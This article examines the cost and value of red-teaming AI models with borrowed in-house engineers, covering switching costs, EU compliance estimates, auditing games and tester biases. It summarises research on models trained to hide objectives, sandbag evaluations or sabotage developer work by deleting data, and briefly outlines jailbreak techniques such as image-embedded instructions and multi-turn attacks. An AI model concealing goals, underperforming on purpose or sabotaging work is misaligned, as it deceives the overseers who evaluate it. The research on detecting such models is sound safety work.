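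Some interrupted work may never restart. *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (Abad, Karras and colleagues, 2018) found that 23 developers at SET, a German software company, switched away from 59% of their tasks before finishing them and never resumed 29% of those. Some of the abandoned tasks were probably not worth finishing. But if a borrowed engineer leaves useful work half done and nobody returns to it, the hours already spent on it are wasted too, and an estimate of restart time won't include them.

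None of these studies followed engineers through a two-week loan to a red team. The best a company can do with them is to enter the cost of switching as a range that starts near zero and see whether varying it changes the conclusion.

### Sixty engineers, six of them on loan

Suppose six engineers from a group of 60 spend two weeks of one quarter on an exercise. These figures are all assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works.

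| Item | Assumed hours | Assumed basis |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | 480 | 6 engineers, 2 weeks, 40 hours a week |
| Preparation | 40 | One person for a week |
| Triage | 60 | 10 hours per borrowed engineer |
| Retesting | 60 | 10 hours per borrowed engineer |
| Switching | 96 | 16 hours per borrowed engineer |
| Testing that would have happened anyway | 0 | The exercise replaces no other tests |
| **Diverted hours** | **736** | |
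| Repairs, shown separately | 300 | |
| **Diverted hours and repairs** | **1,036** | |

Assuming each engineer works 40 hours a week for 13 weeks, with no holidays, the group has 31,200 hours in the quarter. The exercise takes 2.4% of those hours, or 3.3% with repairs. At an assumed $150 an hour, the diverted time costs $110,400, or $155,400 with repairs. Computing costs are assumed to be negligible.

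The hourly price works out to $312,000 a year, or a salary of about $178,000 after dividing by PM&C's multiplier of 1.75. That salary is plausible for an experienced software engineer in the United States, but probably low for a specialist at a leading AI company.

The 2.4% is also an average, and the lost time is spread unevenly. Each of the six borrowed engineers spends 96 of the quarter's 520 hours, almost a fifth, on probing and switching. If they are the only people who understand some part of the product, work on that part may stop entirely while the other 54 engineers carry on as usual.

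If the exercise also delays the release by three days, and each day is worth $200,000 to the company (both figures are assumed), the delay adds $600,000. This is more than five times the cost of the diverted hours alone and nearly four times the cost of the hours and repairs together. The total is $710,400 without repairs and $755,400 with them.

The next table shows how the $710,400 estimate would change if each assumption were halved or doubled on its own. In the row for borrowed engineers, their switching time changes too, but preparation, triage and retesting stay the same.

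| Input | Assumed value | Change if halved | Change if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 96 hours | −$7,200 | +$14,400 |
| Preparation, triage and retesting | 160 hours | −$12,000 | +$24,000 |
| Engineers borrowed | 6 | −$43,200 | +$86,400 |
| Value of an hour | $150 | −$55,200 | +$110,400 |
| Length of the delay | 3 days | −$300,000 | +$600,000 |

Switching, the subject of the research above, has the least effect on the estimate, and eliminating it would cut the staff cost by only 13%. A launch delay has by far the largest effect. At $200,000 a day, a delay of a little over half a day costs more than all the diverted hours. Even a one-in-five chance of a three-day delay has an expected cost of $120,000, which is also more than the staff cost. So the first thing to find out is whether the launch will have to wait for the testers.

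If it won't, the hourly cost and the number of borrowed engineers become the most important inputs. If the engineers are scarce and their work is worth $400 an hour, the same 736 hours would cost $294,400.

Managers can reduce delay by starting the exercise earlier, on a nearly finished version, while other launch preparations continue. The testers will then have to repeat some attacks on the final version. Doubling the retesting from 60 hours to 120 would cost $9,000, less than a twentieth of the cost of one day's delay in this example. Managers can also lend more people. Borrowing 12 engineers instead of six adds $86,400, which the company would recover if the larger team finished half a day sooner. Extra people only help with attacks that can be carried out at the same time.

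When a day of delay costs more than a whole exercise, a company has a much stronger financial reason to shorten testing than to save on staff. That would fit the complaints about OpenAI's deadlines in the press reports, although those reports give no figures for what a later launch would have cost.

### How to measure the inputs

After one or two exercises, a company can replace many of these assumptions with its own figures. The simplest method is a time log, in which everyone involved records their hours each day under the headings in the formula. This works well for preparation, probing and triage, because people generally know which of these they were doing. It works badly for switching, because an engineer who returns to an old project can record eight hours of work on it without knowing that the same work would have taken six without the interruption.

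People are also unreliable judges of changes in their own working habits. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares developers' survey answers about the effects of AI tools with logs of their activity. In the survey, 53% saw no change in how often they switched between contexts, 26% thought they switched more and 21% thought they switched less. The logs showed a small increase of about 6.4 switches a month among AI users and a decrease of about 7.6 among developers who didn't use AI. Ma and colleagues cite a similar gap at Microsoft, where records of engineers' software use explained less than half of the variation in how productive they felt.

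Automatic logs don't rely on engineers' memory, but they record only what happens on the computer. *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow* (2023) includes a diary study in which engineers noted when they were deeply absorbed in their work. Most of the engineers (66%) were absorbed while coding, but they also reported absorption during other tasks, and the researchers found no consistent set of activities that distinguished it. A program that counts changes to code would therefore miss some concentrated work, such as an hour a tester spends thinking up an attack.

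Ticket records are a second option. Most software teams already use a tracking tool in which each task or fault has its own entry, or ticket, with dates and an owner. Abad and colleagues used such records from a Canadian software company to study 4,910 tasks by 17 developers. They found that tasks were disrupted more when developers chose to switch away than when other people interrupted them, although most of the 132 developers in a separate survey believed the opposite.

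For red-teaming, tickets are most useful for triage, repairs and retesting, since each finding should have one. They cover probing poorly because nobody opens a ticket for an attack that fails. They also record dates more reliably than effort. A ticket that stays open for three days may represent three hours of work, so a company that adds up open time will overestimate its hours. Similarly, "disruptive" in the study by Abad and colleagues refers to how long a task stayed suspended and how many other interruptions occurred in the meantime, not to lost output.

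The third method ignores hours and looks at output. The company compares what the lending group produced before and during the quarter of the exercise, then makes the same comparison for a similar group that lent nobody. Say the lending group finished 300 tasks in the earlier quarter and 285 in the quarter of the exercise, a drop of 5%. The other group went from 200 to 196, a drop of 2%, perhaps because of holidays. The difference of three percentage points is the estimated effect of the exercise. Applied to 31,200 hours, it would come to 936. (These numbers are invented too.)

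This is the only one of the three methods that can detect slow restarts and the burden on colleagues who cover for the missing engineers. It needs the comparison group. Measuring only the AI users in *Evolving with AI* would have shown a modest rise in switching and missed the fall among non-users. But developers in that study presumably chose whether to use AI, and a group that lends engineers may likewise differ from one that doesn't, for instance because it was already less busy.

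The bigger difficulty is that normal variation in a 60-person group's output can easily hide an effect of two or three per cent. Tasks also vary so much in size that counting them is a crude measure of output. A company would need to repeat the comparison over many exercises before trusting the result. Since switching hours add little to the total, time logs for the exercise and tickets for the follow-up work will usually be enough to estimate the cost.

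### The Future Society's estimate from 2023

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is an early attempt to estimate the cost of such work for large AI models. The AI policy nonprofit published it while European lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. It set out to estimate what the strictest version under negotiation, Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, would cost the developer of a general-purpose model.

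For internal evaluations, it assumed a company would need five extra full-time staff for three months. Two would be red-teamers or research scientists at €424,906 a year, the highest advertised salary it found for such a job, and three would be operations and legal staff at €200,000 a year. Together they would cost about €362,500 for the three months. At 40 hours a week, they would work roughly 2,600 hours, including 1,040 by the two technical staff.

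That figure is for a model trained with 10^24 operations. The Future Society added about €101,000 for outside evaluation, including the company staff who would support the evaluators, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was 1.34% of the investment needed to build the model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total was about €1.4 million, but only 0.07% of the investment. For GPT-4, it was 0.22%. The Future Society called these costs negligible and argued that the EU could safely impose stricter rules.

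Like the formula above, the estimate subtracts what companies were already doing, so the five people are in addition to existing red teams. This is the right way to estimate the cost of a new rule, but the percentages don't measure the full cost of red-teaming.

The percentages also depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware, which made up €413 million of its €457 million investment figure for GPT-4. But a company can use the same chips for other models afterwards. If GPT-4 used the hardware for three months of an assumed four-year life, its share of the hardware cost would be about €26 million. The investment would then fall to €69 million, and compliance's share of it would rise from 0.22% to about 1.5%, which is still small.

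The percentage falls for larger models largely because The Future Society assumed that each tenfold increase in training computation makes evaluation take one-third longer but multiplies the cost of hardware by ten. It had no measurements of how testing time grows, and testers have much more to examine in a model that can use tools, write software and work alone for hours than they had in the chatbots of 2023.

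Article 28b never took effect in that form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the final rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission starts enforcing them a year later. Four teams of three, each working for the Code of Practice's example period, would put in 1,920 hours, nearly twice the 1,040 that The Future Society allowed for technical staff. At The Future Society's top salary, those hours would cost about €390,000 instead of €212,000, although some would replace testing that a company already does.

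Developers also release models more often. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in about five months, from September 2025 to February 2026. If red-teaming each model took a team of five three months, the work would keep two such teams busy for most of that time. Closely related models can share tests, so the third exercise should take less work than the first, but estimating a year's budget still requires the number of models as well as the cost per model.

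The salaries, which were generous in 2023, leave out benefits and overheads. PM&C's multiplier would raise the €362,500 to about €634,000, which is probably too high, because overheads such as desk rent don't rise with salary. A later official estimate is of the same order of magnitude as The Future Society's. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that in 2024 Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost of compliance at roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year after that. But this estimate was for a "high-risk" system, such as one used in hiring, which has different obligations.

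Correcting the staff costs doesn't change the main finding. If internal evaluation of GPT-4 had cost three times as much as The Future Society assumed, total compliance costs would still have been about 3% of the smaller investment, €69 million. Leaving out the cost of delay is a more serious problem with the estimate. At the $200,000 a day assumed for the 60-engineer group, holding back a release for two weeks would cost $2.8 million, well above the €1.4 million that The Future Society calculated for its largest model.

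## What insiders know and what that knowledge is worth

The main reason for a company to use its own engineers, rather than hire outside testers and leave the engineers to their normal work, is that they already know the system. Some of what they know only saves time, because an outsider could work it out with a few tests. Other knowledge leads them to faults that an outsider would probably never look for.

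### How system knowledge helps

Testers who know what a model can't do can skip whole families of attacks. A small model may be unable to read coded instructions, for example, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that it may also know too little about weapons to need testing in that field. They also found that the larger Phi-3 models generally followed instructions better, which may make them easier to jailbreak, so testers who know this can spend more time on the larger ones. Sometimes inside knowledge saves little time, because an outsider can send a model a harmless sentence in code and see within a minute whether it understands. Finding out how much a model knows about biology takes much longer, and the developer may already have the answer.

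Engineers also tend to know which parts of a product are old and which ones a team finished in a hurry. In a hypothetical product with ten components, one has a serious fault, and a tester has time to examine five. A tester who picks five at random has a 50% chance of finding the fault. An engineer knows that colleagues rushed three of the components, and there is a 70% chance that the fault is in one of those. If the engineer checks these three and two of the other seven, the chance of finding the fault rises to about 79%. But the same knowledge can also mislead, because the chance falls to 29% if the fault is in one of the seven components that the engineer trusts.

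Knowing which shortcuts a developer took in training can also guide testers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer that trains a system on data from an unrepresentative group of people. A tester who knows who those people were can guess which social biases to look for.

Knowing how a model was trained also helps to explain odd behaviour. A model might give a country's population whenever it mentions the country, put chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong and end its answers by recommending films. Someone who knows the training data might recognise that these quirks, which look unrelated to an outsider, have a common cause, as they did in a model that Anthropic built for the experiment described below.

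An insider who finds a fault can usually find out who is responsible for the component, show them the problem and ask whether a repair is practical. An outsider often has to send a report to a general contact and wait. There seem to be no published figures on how much time this saves. Casper and colleagues explain that an outsider's report may also be less useful, because testers who see only a system's outputs can show that it fails but can say little about why. The developer may then just train the model on the bad examples and leave the cause in place.

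### Could outsiders have found Microsoft's faults?

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five of their operations in detail. The last column of this table is a judgement based on those descriptions.

| Case | What the testers did | Could an outsider have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content from an image-reading model | Laid the instructions over a picture and sent it through the model's programming interface | Yes, with the same interface |
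| Automated scam | Assured the model that nobody would come to harm, then connected it to speech software | Yes, because the other tools were readily available |
| Users in distress | Held long conversations in the role of a distressed person | Yes, and a psychologist might judge the replies better |
| Gender bias in an image generator | Sent prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss" many times and labelled the pictures | Yes |
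| Outdated FFmpeg in a video service | Scanned the application's services and sent a doctored file | Probably, but more slowly |

Inside knowledge would have helped most with FFmpeg. An engineer can look up its version in a list of the service's software, while an outsider has to infer it from how the service responds. For the other four, the testers only needed to be able to send inputs to the model and read its replies.

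In the operation that extracted private user data, the testers got the names of the product's internal functions by prompting the system, although an insider could have read them in the source code. Looking them up would have been faster but would not have shown whether a real attacker could discover them.

So inside knowledge was not clearly necessary in any of these cases. They may not be typical, because Microsoft chose them to illustrate its methods, and a company may be reluctant to publish faults that only its own engineers could have found. The red team's more obvious advantage was that it could test products before release, when most outsiders could not.

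Outsiders with early access have made important discoveries too. Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teaming of GPT-4o's speech feature found cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Red-teamers also got past the safeguards against sexual content in OpenAI's DALL-E image generators by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. Neither discovery obviously required knowledge of how OpenAI had built the systems.

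### Anthropic's auditing game

Employees often have more access and more knowledge than outsiders, so it is hard to tell which of the two helps them. But a new engineer may have access to a model's weights without knowing how colleagues trained it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known experiment in this area. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret goal and varied the access they gave four teams of researchers who were challenged to discover it.

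*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained. It first learned from invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, which are systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to answers that recommended films. Further training taught the model to exploit such flaws, and a final stage taught it to hide that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, whether or not this helped the user.

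The four teams had about three days. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, as a customer would, and did not discover it. The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data and interpretability, the study of what a model's internal calculations represent.

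The experiment is weaker evidence for using insiders than it appears, because it did not compare employees with outsiders. When they started, none of the teams knew how Anthropic had trained the model, so none had the knowledge of an engineer who had worked on it. Only one team had restricted access, and it may have failed partly for other reasons, such as its members' skills. Searching the training data was also unusually useful, because the documents described the flaws openly. If a model develops a flaw by accident, its developer is unlikely to find an explanation of it in the training data.

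### Later versions of the game

Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When the researchers pooled the findings of many investigators run in parallel, the success rate rose to 42%. The data search and the interpretability tools were crucial, which fits the failure of the human team that had neither. However, Anthropic had used this challenge while developing the agents, so the results may not carry over to other models.

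Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3, whose weights are public, and released it with its training data. They tried two ways of getting the model to drop its role as an assistant. One made it write the user's next message, and the other made it continue a description of the assistant in the third person. In the original experiment, these methods had revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts. With the new model, both rates fell to nearly zero after it had learned to resist questioning. The researchers also looked inside the model and found a feature that became active when the model exploited several different flaws. They didn't organise another contest between teams, and they were unsure whether this feature would have led an auditing team to the hidden objective.

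The case for internal access looks weaker in a much larger set of tests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator then tried to identify the behaviour, using 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the model's internals. It had a second AI model write many varied texts for the tested model to continue.

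Tools that examined or altered the internals helped with only some of the models. Where the researchers had implanted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker of two methods to stop the model confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Where they had used example conversations instead, the tools made almost no difference. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, sometimes failed to use a helpful tool, misread its results or didn't turn good evidence into a hypothesis. A stronger investigator might get more out of the same tools. Still, the usefulness of a tool depended on how the researchers had trained the target, which suggests that someone who knew the model's training history would have a better idea of which tools to try first.

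Human auditors struggled even with fairly deep access in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities in tests, and the other three were harmless. A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. They could read the models' internal activity but not train them, and they classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to do some training, they got two right.

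The red team had deliberately given models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, and in the first phase the auditors wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Anyone who knew how the red team had trained the models would have recognised these habits as decoys immediately. In an ordinary exercise, knowing how a model was trained could also save testers from investigating harmless oddities, although few developers plant them on purpose.

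An experienced insider did much better in a test of Anthropic's pre-release checks. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. They did not train the saboteurs to avoid detection. An automated agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's reports and average scores had exposed only one of the saboteurs. Bowman caught the other two by reading some of the most suspicious transcripts.

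This shows that an experienced person could add a great deal to an automated audit, but not that the person had to be an employee. A careful outsider could also have spotted the open statements of intent to sabotage Anthropic in some transcripts.

### Whether inputs and outputs are enough

Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and internal calculations, and grey-box access covers some of this. "Outside-the-box" access covers background material such as code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

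"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a system and see its outputs. A system has so many possible inputs that auditors with only this access must guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. They also can't study an input filter separately from the model behind it, or train the model further to see whether a dangerous ability returns. Testing with further training matters because other researchers have undone safety training almost completely with a small number of harmful examples.

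The paper's strongest argument is that white-box access helps auditors show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to suit a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can collect many answers that show no bias, but the next one might be different. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether the model's internal calculations differ depending on whether the user claims to be liberal or conservative. If they don't, this is much better evidence that the model won't pander to either. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for checking this are still imperfect.

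*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. This access provides concrete evidence about the specific system, and the auditor doesn't need to understand how the system works inside. Auditors can also easily query the system repeatedly, and its answers reflect how it would behave in practice. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since the necessary minimum may still not be enough.

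How much access testers need depends on what they want to establish. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, hand-written attacks often worked as well as attacks calculated from a model's internals, and sometimes better. The team was imitating real attackers, who rarely have full access to a commercial system. White-box access is more valuable to an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden objective, which is a harder task. But the sandbagging game shows that auditors with deeper access can still reach the wrong conclusions.

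### What a developer can hand over

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that outside evaluators need: access to the model, information about it and time. It combines these into three access levels, each including everything in the level before. The table lists the main elements.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
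|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including versions without safety training, and read its reasoning | Its standing instructions and tools, topics in the training data, how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Train it on chosen data and see the probabilities of its possible outputs | Settings used in the product, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Models with much greater abilities |
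| AL3 | Examine and change its internal calculations | Contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could already provide AL2. They say white-box access for outside evaluators is untried on closed models, whose weights are not public.

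They also argue that one kind of help can't simply replace another. Some hidden faults are very hard to detect from outputs, even for an evaluator who has the full training data, and an evaluator with only a week has no time to read a large set of internal reports. But an evaluator who can see output probabilities needs fewer samples for the same statistical precision, which partly makes up for a short deadline.

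A developer can give outsiders much of the insider's advantage, including anything its engineers have written down, such as code, lists of components and the results of earlier tests. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, requires carefully chosen settings that a developer may have spent weeks or months finding. Sharing those settings along with the weights would save outsiders from repeating that work.

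In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor such material (real standing instructions, tool definitions and codebases) and measured how hard it was to tell the auditor's tests from real use. In tests for reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a good score, the average realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly.

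Sharing more with outside testers adds to the staff time that their testing already takes. Charnock and colleagues note that developers need people to protect the shared material from leaks, and those with the right experience may be busy.

Other knowledge is tacit. People use it but haven't written it down, and perhaps couldn't. Casper and colleagues quote Anthropic's comments on an early audit by METR, then called ARC Evals. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised that it could have helped METR identify concerning behaviour more successfully. Getting a model to perform near its limits is difficult, and Anthropic wrote that most of the expertise in this was inside AI companies. Developers have an interest in making their own help seem necessary, but this admission was also awkward for Anthropic, because it implied that the audit might have missed some of what its model could do.

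Tacit knowledge probably includes knowing which instructions get the best work out of a model, how earlier versions behaved, and which colleague to ask about a strange result. Outsiders can't request this knowledge as a document because nobody has written it down, and they may not know what questions to ask. The developer can make an engineer available to them, but this takes more staff time, and Casper and colleagues warn that an audit loses its independence if the developer can influence it freely. A former employee could take much of this knowledge to an outside team, although it would become less useful as the developer changed its systems.

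Nobody seems to have measured how much this tacit knowledge is worth. A direct test would compare the faults found by employees and by outsiders of similar skill who had the same access, documents and time, but none of the auditing games included this comparison.

### Where engineers need specialists

An engineer can know how a model works without being able to judge whether its medical advice is dangerous. They may flag instructions for a weapon that would never work, or overlook a short answer that solves a skilled attacker's last remaining problem. This is why Microsoft's red team needed experts to rate some answers in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science. Although the team has its roots in security testing, cybersecurity is a broad field and a tester may know only part of it.

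Software doesn't solve the problem either. In early 2025, the team found that a language model could judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contained hate speech, but was less reliable in specialised fields. Newer models are probably better judges. For conversations with people in distress, the team worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe realistic situations, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible harm to the user by severity.

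The expertise a company needs also changes with the product. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour when it tested GPT-4, while misleading pictures and bias mattered more for DALL-E 3. Engineers who had worked on both would have known useful things about each system but had little of the subject expertise needed to test either.

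Language and culture are further gaps. The Phi-3.5 models had safety training only in English, and Microsoft's red team tested them in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not know whether this would hold for languages with less training data. The filters at Kulkarni's company worked much less well in Marathi than in English, which is a reason to doubt that it would. Translating English tests would not be enough, because the same sentence can be harmless in one country and a serious provocation in another.

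## How shared assumptions narrow the search for faults

A red team that includes specialists and translators can still miss a whole class of faults if everyone on it pictures the system in the same way. Psychologists call this common picture a shared mental model. It can create such a blind spot when testers list the harms to test for, choose what to type, judge the model's answers or decide which reports to believe.

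Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of hostile prompts for testing language models. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The researchers invited 16 people from industry but only three agreed, so the interviews are better evidence of how the field thinks than of how any developer's own staff work.

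### Which harms get onto the list

Few testers write a list of harms from scratch. Ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing datasets, and they generally adopted the previous researchers' decisions about what counts as harm. One considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy, but covering every category doesn't help testers find harms the taxonomy leaves out.

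Writing a new list doesn't remove the problem. One interviewee's team tested models for prejudice against stigmatised groups. They collected stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept only those that they and people living in the United States found reasonable. A stigma that matters mainly in India or Korea might be left out, and the team would write no prompts about it, however long they worked.

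The best-known experiments on this kind of narrowing come from engineering design. Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly, in *Computer-based ‘mental set’ tasks*, describe how Jansson and Smith (1991) asked designers for ideas for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that wouldn't spill. Some also received a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws, such as features that contradicted the instructions. These designers tended to copy its main features, including the flaws, even when told not to. According to *Design Fixation: A Cognitive Model*, the researchers had presented the picture only as a guide to the format they wanted.

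The participants included final-year students and practising engineers. According to anonymous study notes on the experiments, 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), 31 students took part in the measuring cup experiment, 16 of whom saw the example, and 13 professional engineers from a company in Texas took part in a separate experiment.

Later researchers disagree about how hard this copying is to prevent. In *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003) gave two of the same problems to 89 undergraduates who were not designers. Those who saw a flawed example also copied from it, so the effect does not require expertise. But it disappeared in a group that was also told to avoid the example's flaws. In follow-up experiments, reported in *Following the wrong footsteps*, they again found that such instructions reduced copying. In *Overcoming design fixation through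 education and creativity methods*, Maier, Onarheim and Friis-Olivarius reduced copying by teaching teams of master's students about the effect, although they had only 12 teams. Attempts to repeat the original result have also been mixed. Mechanical engineers copied the example in one experiment, but industrial designers did not.

A standard list of harms could affect testers in the same way as the picture of the bicycle rack, but nobody seems to have tested this. The designers worked alone on a short task, whereas a company can revise a list of harms for months and ask many people to comment. In the University of Cambridge's *Thinking inside the box*, Crilly says that little is known about fixation in long professional projects with experienced teams. Existing lists also remind testers of harms they would have forgotten.

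A sensible compromise is for testers to write down their own ideas before they see the standard list. Microsoft's advice to begin with an open-ended round has roughly this effect. The wording of the list may matter too. *How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering* describes earlier experiments in which people designed less creative products when given a set of wishes as formal requirements than when given the same wishes as uncertain ideas. A list headed "some harms we have thought of" might therefore leave testers more room for their own ideas than one headed "harms to test".

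### Which inputs testers try

People can test an idea many times without discovering that it is wrong. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted. The rule was that the numbers had to increase. A student who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and would get a yes each time. The student could learn that this rule was too narrow only by trying a set that broke it, such as 1, 2, 3.

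Six students named the right rule at their first attempt, 22 named a wrong one, and one never named any. The successful six tried eight sets on average before answering, while the 22 tried 3.7. The six also tried about 1.8 sets that conflicted with their reasoning for every one that agreed with it, whereas the others tried about one conflicting set for every four that agreed.

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports a similar habit in two experiments. The testers tended to try only what was described in the specification, the document that sets out what a program should do. If a form is specified to accept ages from 18 to 99, for example, such a tester will enter 18, 40 and 99 but may never try −5 or leave the box empty. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005) reports about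 four tests designed to show that a program works for every one that challenges it.

There is some evidence that experience helps. Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, found that the bias was weaker among more expert testers and those with a more complete specification, but still strong in every condition they tried. When skilled computer scientists had no specification, they invented one and tested the program against it.

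Time pressure seems to strengthen testers' preference for tests that match the specification. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023) found this effect when they combined the results of four experiments in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*. The original experiment, with 42 students, had not detected it on its own.

The four-to-one ratio probably doesn't apply to red-teamers, who set out to make a system fail. But they can still favour tests that confirm their theory of how it fails. Someone who thinks role-play is a model's weak point may write 50 role-play prompts, find several faults and be satisfied without trying any other kind of attack.

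One common assumption is that an attack is a single message. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 focused on single prompts. But a model that refuses a direct question about building a bomb may answer it during a longer conversation that hides the purpose. The researchers cite a study in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English. One interviewee pointed out that a model can be safe in any one language but fail when a sentence mixes several.

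Example attacks in a briefing may narrow the search further. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) had people sketch new members of a category, such as creatures that might live on a planet like Earth. Half first saw three example creatures, all with four legs, two antennae and a tail. In all three experiments, people who had seen examples were more likely to include the examples' features in their own designs. In *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, Smith suggests that other people's ideas in a brainstorming session can have the same effect, by making those ideas easier to recall and others harder to recall.

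A successful attack can also stop testers from looking for others. Neroni and colleagues describe experiments in which even expert chess players missed a three-move checkmate when a more familiar five-move one was available, but found it when the familiar one didn't work. In their own experiment, Neroni and colleagues had 36 people with engineering qualifications design bridges in a computer game. Some bridges needed every anchor point to hold, while others could be cheaper with fewer. Participants who got stuck in one way of building missed the cheaper designs.

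A red team with one reliable jailbreak is in a fairly similar position, especially since the chess players were experts in their own field. An easy remedy is to forbid the known attack for a day and see what else people try.

Tests that try to confirm a suspicion are often the right ones, however. If a tester suspects that a model leaks private data when someone asks in French, the obvious test is to ask in French. Such tests mislead when the suspicion is correct but too narrow, as in Wason's puzzle. If the model leaks data in every language except English, every French prompt will produce a leak, and the developer may repair only the French case.

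People may also be better at attacking an idea when they didn't think of it themselves. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently looked for evidence against a hypothesis when they only had to evaluate it, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with it. A red team could have one tester write down where the model seems safe and another try to prove those claims wrong. Giving the second job to a language model may not be enough, because *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* reports preliminary evidence that ChatGPT also shows confirmation bias when it designs software tests.

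### Which outputs look wrong

A model's answer becomes a finding only if someone notices something wrong with it. This can be hard for people who know the system well, because they can't easily imagine how the answer would look to someone who doesn't.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, studied this difficulty with money at stake. People who knew companies' actual earnings had to predict the guesses of people who didn't. They would have done best to ignore the real figures, but they couldn't do so completely, and their predictions leaned towards what they knew. The bias was about half as large when participants traded in a market, where mistakes cost them money.

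Suppose a travel company's chatbot writes "Your seat is reserved" before it has booked anything. The engineers know the booking goes through only when the customer presses a button, so they see the message as slightly careless wording. A customer who believes the message may close the page and later arrive at the airport without a ticket. An engineer could read hundreds of such conversations without marking any as faulty.

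The experiment tested how well people predict what less-informed people think, so its results apply best to faults that affect ordinary users. They apply much less to skilled attackers, who may know almost as much as the engineers. A tester also needs more knowledge than an ordinary user to judge whether a model has written a working exploit. A company can therefore still use its most knowledgeable engineers as testers, but it should have someone else read the conversations with customers.

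Language and nationality affect these judgments too. One interviewee described asking a model, in English and in Chinese, whether long phone use would affect the user's eyesight. The English answer sarcastically warned of inevitable damage, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. A tester who reads only one of these languages would miss the contrast. Another interviewee, who was working abroad, couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home.

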